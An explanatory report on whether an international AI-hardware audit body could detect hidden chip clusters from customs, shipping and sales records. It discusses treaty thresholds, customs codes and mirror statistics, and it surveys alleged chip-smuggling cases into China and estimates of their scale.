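# Could an international auditor find hidden AI computing projects from trade, shipping and related records?

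## What would the auditor be looking for, and in which records?

Developing the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised computer chips. The chips are expensive, a handful of companies make them, and most cross at least one border before they are used. Proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development therefore focus largely on hardware. States would declare their large stocks of chips and accept checks on them. Such an agreement would work only if nobody kept an undeclared stock.

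An audit authority would be an international body that the agreement empowers to examine records about AI hardware. It would look for covert projects, meaning AI development that a state must declare under the agreement but that someone keeps hidden. No such authority exists, so evidence on what one could find comes from export control enforcement, open-source investigations, modelling, and older inspection regimes for nuclear and other weapons.

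### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training AI models (the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers) or for running them afterwards. The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of them. The chips usually arrive inside a server, a rack-mounted computer that commonly holds eight, though Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 into a single system. An auditor has to know the server model, because a shipment listed as ten servers could contain 80 chips or 720. A cluster is a group of AI chips linked so that they can work on one job.

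Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), with one H100e equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines this capacity as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824, a score called total processing performance. A chip with twice that score counts as two H100e.

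The draft would require states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two eight-chip H100 servers would not have to be registered, but adding a third in the same building would put the cluster over the threshold. The threshold is based partly on how long a training run would take. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs above 10²². An H100 working at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred chips would reach 10²⁴ in 117 days, a thousand in under twelve days, and ten thousand in just over one day.

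Under rules like these, even a hidden stock of a few hundred chips would be worth finding, and a thousand chips fill only 125 eight-chip servers. The stock worth finding also shrinks over time, because better training methods have historically cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's number. This is one reason the draft would restrict research as well as hardware.

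### From the factory to the data centre

A chip's supply chain involves the fewest firms at its start, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic (the part of the chip that calculates), using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the two. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, so a Chinese chip bound for a Chinese data centre may never go through customs.

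After packaging, chips reach customers by several routes. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Others buy from one of many small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro. A server sold this way may change hands several times, and each transfer leaves paperwork.

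| Step | Record | What it contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, packaging, testing | Production log | Chips started, finished and rejected | Manufacturer |
| Server assembly and sale | Purchase order, invoice | Buyer, product, quantity, price | Seller and buyer |
| Permission to export | Export licence, end-use statement | Approved quantity, destination, user and purpose | Licensing agency, exporter |
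| Departure | Export declaration | Goods, value, sender, recipient | Customs and export agencies |
| Carriage | Air waybill, or bill of lading for sea and other transport | Contents of one shipment and the parties to it | Carrier, sender, recipient |
| Carriage | Manifest | All the cargo on one ship or aircraft | Carrier, customs |
| Entry | Import declaration | Class of goods, value, importer | Customs of the importing country |
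| Installation | Receiving report, inventory log, rack map | Quantities, serial numbers, position in the building | Data-centre operator |

Trade records are the licences, invoices and customs declarations that document goods crossing a border. Customs officers sort goods by HS code, the international number for a class of goods. Goods are declared once on departure and again on entry, so an analyst can compare what one country reports as exports with what its partner reports as imports, a method called mirror statistics. Many goods travel through an intermediate country. Such transshipment is lawful and ordinary, but it splits one journey into two sets of papers, which makes diversion (moving goods to a user or place other than the one declared) easier.

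The records are weakest on where chips end up. Avellar and Grunewald note that US licence applications and export filings show what a company has shipped over time, but not what is in a given building today. US record-keeping rules require inventory logs only from a special class of approved foreign data centres, which must also report twice a year. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods. Following a chip through a foreign reseller's books requires that country's cooperation, and nobody has the resources to trace every chip this way. Avellar and Grunewald propose random samples instead. They expect document checks alone to catch only evaders of low or moderate skill, because documents can be false and owners can hide behind other companies.

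### The agreements that would need an auditor

No international body can see this trail today. US export filings, for instance, are open to three American agencies but not to the public. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider creating a body that would set standards for advanced AI and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A day later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*).

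Washington and Beijing have made a little progress in bilateral talks. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they agreed that month to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that their presidents agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though neither government has explained how that will work. Such talks may build confidence, but they fall far short of letting a foreign auditor read customs records.

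Researchers have written the detailed proposals. A draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would limit training, require each state to file a register of clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days, require advance notice of every transfer of AI chips, and create a governing council that would begin with only the United States and China. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That proposal starts with reporting and independent testing of the largest training runs.

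Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical thresholds. The thresholds for banning training span a thousandfold range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two of the four would also require licenses for computing above a certain speed, with limits equal to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100e. Lower thresholds make the auditor's job harder, since a body that must find every cluster of 17 chips has far more buildings to check than one that must find every cluster of 10,000.

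The auditor would look for hardware, although the worry is about what AI models can do. The usual reason, given in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, is that even developers struggle to verify the inner workings of their models, while chips are physical goods whose movement states can control. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are hopeful about this approach, but judge that states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules on data-centre computation.

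### Missing, located, or caught in the act

A claim that an auditor could "detect" hidden computing may mean three different things.

Finding a hidden project may mean knowing that chips are missing. Chip accounting, which compares the numbers of chips made, sold, installed and retired, can show that a few thousand are unaccounted for and perhaps identify the last known buyer. Such a gap is weak evidence of a covert project, since chips also sit in warehouses, break, or go unrecorded through careless bookkeeping.

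Finding a hidden project may mean locating its chips precisely enough to send someone to the address. Even when nobody is hiding anything, far more chips can be traced to an owner than to an address. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounted for 15% of the total.

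Finding a hidden project may also mean learning what its chips are doing. An invoice cannot show whether a server is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The auditor would need instruments or inspectors at the site, or an employee willing to talk, and would have to find the site first. Technical research often assumes the site is already known. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, presents a way to gather evidence of undeclared work on a known cluster but does not cover undeclared clusters.

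Trade and shipping records mainly help an auditor work out whether chips are missing. They can also help locate the chips if the delivery address is genuine, but they reveal little about how the chips are used. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. A violator may combine the two. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a developer who tests forbidden methods on a small secret cluster, then does the heavy training on a large, monitored one. Customs records would not expose that plan, but a review of the work on the monitored cluster might.

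### One site, one country or several

Distributed training means training one model on chips at several sites that exchange updates over a network. Each site can then be much smaller than the single data centre the job would otherwise need.

Harack and colleagues think it prudent to assume that splitting a computing job across data centres will soon reduce efficiency only slightly, so checks must cover small data centres too. To account for such splitting, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count chips in separate places as one cluster if they work together on a job.

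What an auditor can learn from records depends heavily on whether a project's sites are in one country or several. A project spread over ten sites in one country may import all its chips through one port, then move them by domestic lorry without any customs paperwork. The border records would show the total number of chips but not how they were divided among the sites. One government also controls all of those records, so an auditor couldn't rely on them if that government runs the project. A project spread over several countries leaves declarations with several customs services. Each declaration may look small, and no single service sees the total. An international authority could add them up, provided that it recognised the buyers as parts of one enterprise.

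### How much the authority may see

An auditor limited to public records would have the same sources as any journalist: company accounts, building permits, published trade statistics, shipping data sold by commercial firms, and satellite pictures. It would not need any state's consent.

An auditor with access to confidential records would also check customs declarations, licence files, and the sales ledgers of chip designers, server builders and distributors. Wasil and colleagues class customs data analysis as a national technical means because a government can study its own files without asking the suspect. The term covers a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools for checking compliance. An international authority has no customs service, so governments would have to hand over their files, and companies would have to share sales records that they keep from competitors.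 Scher and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which international inspectors spot-check samples of the sales data.

If the auditor could inspect sites as well as records, its staff could visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on the racks with those in the records. States would probably insist on managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The IAEA already combines records and inspections. It keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them using visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

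Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and on-site inspections as high. These are their own judgements about US export controls, where the inspecting government can withhold future chips from anyone who refuses a visit. An international body might not have that power. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that inspectors need a record of which chips should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there.

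## What can customs and shipping records show about AI hardware?

A customs declaration names the sender (shipper) and recipient (consignee), describes the goods, and gives their HS code, value, quantity, weight and origin. A carrier's manifest adds the ports or airports on the route, and normally gives the number of packages and their weight but no price.

The declared price would help an auditor a great deal, because AI servers cost far more per kilogram than ordinary ones. At 2025 prices, an eight-chip H100 server costs about $250,000 and weighs around 130 kilograms, or about $1,900 a kilogram. An ordinary web server might cost $8,000 and weigh 20 kilograms, or $400 a kilogram. A declaration at $1,900 a kilogram would be worth checking even if it said only "computer equipment". An auditor with only the manifest couldn't make this comparison, because it would show the weight of the boxes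 but not their price.

### Ships are more open than aircraft

The United States is unusually open about sea cargo. Federal rules in eCFR's *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* let anyone buy a daily file of incoming ship manifests. Each entry can have 22 fields, including the shipper, the consignee, a description of the goods, their weight, the container number and the foreign port of loading. No field gives the goods' value or HS code. Firms such as Panjiva and ImportGenius collect such customs data and sell analysis of it.

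An importer can easily keep its name and its suppliers' names private by asking customs to withhold them, and it does not have to show that publicity would harm it. The request lasts two years, and the importer can renew it. For exports, the rules withhold the foreign consignee's name from everyone, so an outsider tracing chips from an American port would lack the most important name.

Most AI hardware probably does not go by sea. According to *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, a brief from the airlines' trade association IATA, aircraft carry 56% of trade in servers by value and more than 99% of trade in memory chips. These shares come from samples of countries that record how goods travel, and the server figure covers servers of every kind. AI servers may well go by air more often than the average server, since they are worth more per kilogram and their buyers want them quickly.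 Reuters (2026) quoted a freight company as saying that AI and semiconductor shipments had filled Taipei's air cargo hub to capacity in July.

Air manifests are closed to the public in the United States, partly because of a drafting mistake. Congress opened ship manifests to the public in 1984 and added the words "or aircraft" to the law in July 1996. Three months later, it passed a correction that deleted a phrase no longer in the clause, which left the law's meaning unclear. Panjiva and ImportGenius sued for the air manifests and lost. In *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the law requires disclosure only of manifests from waterborne vessels.

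Land transport records are no more open. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance electronic information for air, truck, and rail cargo* (2012) exempts from disclosure, by default, the data that carriers send ahead to American customs. The exemption covers a lot of AI hardware. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, found that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in such goods. These goods can arrive by truck or train from Mexico and by air from Taiwan.

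Other countries vary in how much they disclose. Investigators have obtained records of individual shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and commercial data firms sell some such records. European Union members keep individual declarations confidential and publish only totals by product and trading partner. Anyone planning a covert purchase could route the goods through a country that publishes only totals.

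### The customs code does not identify an AI chip

Where only totals are available, an auditor has to rely on HS codes to pick out AI hardware. The first six digits of a code are the same around the world, and countries may add more of their own. In January 2026, the United States put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, which the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) lists under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. The tariff applies only to goods under those codes whose processing chip meets set technical limits, including a range for total processing performance, the score used to define an H100-equivalent. The American government evidently did not think the codes alone could identify the chips.

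| Code | What it covers | What an auditor might find there |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | AI servers, ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Add-on units of many kinds |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | AI chips on boards, cryptocurrency-mining boards, ordinary circuit boards |
| 8471.90 | Computer equipment without a more specific code | Some rack servers |
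| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers as bare chips | Processors for phones, cars and computers |

The US Court of International Trade classed mining boards with a graphics processor and eight gigabytes of memory as computer parts under code 8473.30, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A clerk who sees only that code cannot tell these boards from AI accelerators, which are also boards with a processor and memory but are far more powerful.

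Customs services may also put similar goods under different codes. In *Information for ruling 600012079* (2024), HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, put a two-processor rack server for web hosting and business software under 8471.90, which is outside the three American codes. That machine was not an AI server, but an auditor who added up the three codes across all countries would miss any servers that customs services classified the same way.

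Customs codes are more useful for following an industry than for finding a buyer. The WTO's *AI-Enabling Products* (2025) matches a list of AI-related products to six-digit codes. Waugh used a language model to do the same with ten-digit US codes, and found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025 and had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for other imports. These lists include everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, so they show the industry's growth clearly but could not reveal a single cluster of a thousand chips.

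A more precise code is possible. C.H. Robinson's *Guidance on Section 232 Semiconductor Import Duties for 2026* (2026), a notice from a logistics company, tells importers to file chips covered by the new tariff under a special US code. In principle, that code separates them from gaming cards and web servers. An international agreement could require every member to create a similar code, which would make honest importers much easier to count. Smugglers would keep using the old code, as would some importers who only wanted to avoid the 25% duty.

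### Comparing two countries' figures

Mirror statistics require only published totals, so an auditor could use them without seeing confidential files. As an example with invented figures, suppose Country A makes AI servers and Country B buys them.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| A's reported exports to B | 1,000 |
| B's reported imports from A | 940 |
| Freight and insurance included in B's figure, at 2% | 18 |
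| B's imports without freight and insurance | 922 |
| **Gap between A's exports and B's imports** | **78** |
| Servers still on their way at the end of the year | 30 |
| Servers that only passed through B on the way to Country C | 30 |
| Servers that B filed under a different code | 18 |
| **Gap left unexplained** | **0** |

Most countries value exports at their own border and imports on arrival, so import figures include shipping costs. Removing those costs widens the gap from $60 million to $78 million. The three other adjustments then close it. Some servers left A in December and reached B in January. The $30 million adjustment is the value of those servers minus the value of servers that left A the year before and reached B this year. Other servers passed through B's airport on their way to a buyer in C. A's exporters knew only that these were going to B, and B did not count goods in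 transit as imports. B's customs officers also classified some servers under a different code, 8471.90.

The accounts balance only because the auditor knew every adjustment exactly. If each of the last three adjustments could be wrong by $10 million, servers worth $30 million might be missing without anyone noticing. At $250,000 each, that is 120 servers with 960 chips. In about twelve days, a cluster of that size could reach the level of training banned under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

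Servers can also go missing when the two countries' totals match. Suppose A exports servers worth $1,000 million, and thieves or smugglers remove 80 of them on the way, worth $20 million and containing 640 chips. B receives servers worth $980 million, adds 2% for freight and insurance, and reports $999.6 million, almost exactly what A reported.

Real trade is larger and less steady than this. *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, an article by Beven in *The Economist*, reports that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. Shipments more than tripled in March, to almost $2 billion. At that rate, one day's trade was worth about $64 million, or about 2,000 chips at the price of H100 servers. A one-day delay at the end of the month could therefore create a gap in the records as large as one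 left by a substantial covert cluster.

The rise is a reason to ask questions, but data-centre growth is a plausible innocent explanation. Capacity in Johor, in southern Malaysia, grew from 10 megawatts in early 2021 to more than 1,500 by 2024, counting projects planned or under construction. Singapore is a similar case. It accounted for nearly 18% of Nvidia's revenue, although Nvidia delivered fewer than 2% of the chips sold there to local addresses. Nvidia says many customers are invoiced in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere. A gap of billions of dollars between Nvidia's accounts and Singapore's import figures would therefore not be evidence of smuggling.

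A more basic weakness of mirror statistics is that they reveal concealed shipments only when the two countries' customs services receive different information. Better data on freight or delays would not fix this. Suppose a company in country B honestly declares 100 servers imported from country A, then sends them to country C as "computer parts". The trade figures for A and B match. The figures for B and C also match if the buyer in C declares computer parts, or if smugglers declare nothing to either country. To notice the loss, the auditor would have to check whether the servers are still in B.

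### What open records have caught

Unlike trade totals, records of individual shipments can show which companies were involved. The open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner (2025) used export data to find six shipments of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. They traced one route from a Vietnamese company called Etron to a company of the same name in Suzhou. Together, the shipments were worth $642,060, about the price of twenty H100 chips.

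*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), published in September 2026 by an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a larger search. It combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and corporate data. The search counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly, so it would have left out a line reading "computer server, 10 units". In the trade data, it found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of one eight-chip H100 server. Together, the shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 chips.

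The government records were purchasing contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. They showed that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. C4ADS's fact sheet on these purchases, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, notes that the chips were often buried in large orders for many products and often sold by regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100 chips for a "refined communications management platform". The United States had restricted exports of the A100 to China since October 2022.

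Contracts like these identify the user of the chips better than a shipping record does, because they include the institution's name and a stated purpose. The fact sheet's weaker examples include a tender for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, and a Peking University order for networking equipment rather than AI chips. All 56 chips in one building would have made a cluster more than three times the size that the draft treaty would require states to register. But they were scattered in twos and fours among buyers in at least six cities, so they are mostly evidence that the trade exists.

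Criminal cases involve far larger sums than the 50 shipments that C4ADS found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and investigative reporting, and estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China through 2025. One allegation it includes concerns $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, and the 50 shipments are worth about half of one percent of that. C4ADS also looked into who owns and controls Megaspeed, a known importer in Singapore that reportedly brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, but its finding of the 50 shipments does not depend on that research.

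The comparison is rough, since the periods and routes differ and an allegation may prove wrong, but it suggests how little open trade data reveal. A thousand H100 chips cost about $31 million. If open records revealed 0.5% of the value of every purchase, they would show about $155,000 of this one, which is less than the average shipment C4ADS found. An auditor who searched the same sources for a covert cluster of a thousand chips and found nothing would therefore have almost no evidence that the cluster didn't exist.

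C4ADS says its figures "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips. Few countries' records are available, and smugglers mislabel goods. The shipments it found may also be unusually easy to find. An exporter in Vietnam or India who sends an H100 to Hong Kong may be breaking American rules but not local ones, and so has less reason to lie to local customs. If an international agreement made the same shipment illegal everywhere, fewer exporters would write "H100" on the customs form, and open records would probably reveal a smaller share of these shipments than they do now.

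Open trade data are better at producing leads. A record that names the exporter, the buyer and the date gives an investigator enough to ask for invoices or visit a warehouse. Such leads may be the most useful thing these records offer a body with no power to demand anything.

### What confidential access would add

An audit authority with access to customs files could see the fields that public data leave out, especially value, HS code and the names that companies have asked to hide. It could also see air, lorry and rail cargo. Governments already collect much of this. American customs receives data on air cargo before a flight leaves for the United States, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025) requires carriers to send more of it. The programme is meant to keep dangerous cargo off aircraft and covers only flights to the United States,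 so an auditor tracking chips sent to Malaysia or China would need files from other governments.

An auditor would gain most from having both countries' files, because they could then compare individual shipments rather than yearly totals. In the invented example, A's customs service would supply a list of every consignment of servers, with its air waybill number, and B's would supply the matching list of arrivals. Freight costs, delays and different codes would no longer matter much, because the auditor could see them for each shipment. A consignment that left A as ten AI servers and reached B as ten power supplies would stand out, as would one that never arrived. The authority would have a list of flights, companies and dates instead of an unexplained $30 million.

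The auditor could also follow goods through a hub. If B's files show that a trading company imported 40 servers in March and exported 40 "computer units" of the same weight to C in April, the auditor has good reason to think they are the same machines. This match would not be visible in published totals, which combine these shipments with thousands of others.

Live customs data would also let an auditor act sooner. AFP's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) relays a report in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. While such a halt lasts, any new Nvidia server that arrives in one of those countries is worth checking. With live data, an auditor could ask about it the same day and perhaps have officers open the crate. An auditor using published statistics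 would have to wait for the month's total, which would count the server under the same code as ordinary computers.

Even complete records would include any false statements the traders had made. Beven's sources describe doctored export papers and goods that pass through several countries and front companies. Comparing export and import records would expose a trader who changed the description of the goods along the way, but not one who declared servers as power supplies from the start. To detect that, the auditor would need the manufacturer's own sales records or a customs officer willing to inspect the goods.

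## How much AI hardware has slipped past the records, and what exposed it?

The closest real test of record-based detection is the smuggling of AI chips into China. The United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips there since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. A smuggler therefore needs papers that name another buyer or destination. American investigators have had to tell false papers from true ones, as an audit authority would. Most of the public evidence comes from criminal charges that no court has tested yet.

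### What prosecutors allege

The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of these went on to China. They give a value for only some of the servers sent to China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

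The records naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user were false. The manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers during a check in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. At eight chips a server, the check could have missed the absence of almost 17,000 chips. The conspirators allegedly reused some of the dummies, with false serial numbers, for a US Commerce Department inspection that December.

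Security cameras filmed the preparations for that inspection, and prosecutors also describe encrypted messages about where in China to send the servers. They do not say in their release what first raised suspicion. But according to a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the number of servers it was ordering. An auditor comparing records of its orders with records of its floor space and power supply would have seen the mismatch.

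AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

In October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer seller called Earthmade Computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), Lui is charged with using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through other countries. An FBI official alleged that the buyer was the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026)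 reports that the false documents named permitted users and destinations, and that the shipments took place in 2023 and 2024.

One order in that case was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million in total, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight. The 27 servers left Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur, and one of Lui's alleged partners later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China. This contradicted the export papers, though it may not be what started the investigation. Two Malaysian shipping companies also paid Earthmade more than $176 million in ten months, which is odd because shipping companies are normally paid to carry servers. The charges against Lui remain allegations.

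The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a smaller case, in which prosecutors allege that four people sent 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. False contracts and export papers hid the destination. The buyer was Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never taken part in a property deal. Anyone who looked up the company would have had reason to ask why an estate agency needed 400 AI chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, those chips equal 126 H100e, nearly eight times the registration threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

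Law enforcement stopped two more Janford exports, one with ten supercomputers and the other with 50 H200 chips. The release doesn't explain how officers learned of them.

In another case, a seller's compliance controls blocked an order before any chips had moved. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the October 2023 order, worth $170 million, for 750 servers, 600 of which allegedly contained restricted chips. The end-user certificates named buyers in Thailand. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed, and prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. Nvidia told CRN that the charges showed its customer checks "work well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). They worked in this case, but the same checks let other buyers through.

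In these cases, the main lie was about who would use the servers and where. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments left the United States for Malaysia or Singapore with papers that looked valid. Exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. Most of the evidence prosecutors cite came from outside the customs files: messages, cameras, payments, and an official who asked where the servers had gone.

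### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Import records played a large part in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg compared the number of GPUs (graphics processors, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells) the company had imported with the number Nvidia's staff found when they visited Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI quotes both figures.

| Step | GPUs |
|---|---|
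| Imported from 2023 to November 2025, at least | 136,000 |
| Catalogued by Nvidia at the sites, about | 86,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **50,000** |

The missing hardware makes up 37% of everything Megaspeed imported. Epoch AI estimates it at about 111,000 H100 equivalents, since most of it seems to be Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If those chips were linked together and worked at the rate assumed earlier for an H100, they could reach the draft treaty's limit for banned training in about two and a half hours.

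Timing may explain some of the gap. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 alone (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). If the import total includes those chips and Nvidia made its count before they were installed, about 32,000 remain unexplained. Some of those may have been in storage. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not give a number.

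The site count is also in doubt, because Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through server builders by 50,000. The two shortfalls may concern the same chips. Either way, Nvidia did not have a reliable figure for how many of its chips Megaspeed owned.

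The November imports are also awkward for Nvidia, which says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. It says the ban is still in force and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. In this case, a trade record did reveal imports that Nvidia's account of its own sales had not.

Megaspeed's ownership might have prompted questions much earlier. *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, to two committees of Congress. A committee aide said that ownership of Megaspeed had passed to an apparent shell company days before Nvidia reviewed it as a customer, and that it had no reported revenue. Teter agreed that the review had found no red flags. He put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list only after it refused to let Nvidia check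 its Malaysian facilities, and Nvidia did not tell the American government. Teter said "I don't think I know that even today" when asked whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

Megaspeed says it takes its export control duties "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with American authorities. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. That inventory could settle much of the question if it lists serial numbers and an outsider can check them against the machines.

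The United States and Singapore have both investigated Megaspeed, but neither has settled the case. The American investigation began in 2024, when monitoring for diverted chips found suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police the next month. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist in November 2026, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). In February 2025, Singapore began investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that police found insufficient evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive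 a year later, but that the prime minister said in November that the investigation of the company would continue.

A gap of this size justifies an inspection, but it does not show that any chips reached China. Epoch AI therefore puts the number of Megaspeed chips diverted there at anywhere from zero to 50,000.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China through 2025 by combining two calculations, one of chips diverted from lawful supply chains and one of smuggled chips resold inside China. Every successfully smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two totals should be similar.

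The diversion calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025. These come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.
2. Reduce that figure, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI assumes, for example, that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers got there. It also applies a general discount, with a middle value of 80%, for the accuracy of the reporting.
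3. Divide by the detection rate, which is the share of smuggled computing power that investigators or journalists have found. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%, although a note to the estimate gives the top of the range as 60%.

The median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the allegations in the first step. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in warehouses, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 H100e to 171,000. The best-supported cases are much smaller. For example, Hao Global accounts for 1,776 H100 chips, which Epoch AI believes reached China, citing a plea deal.

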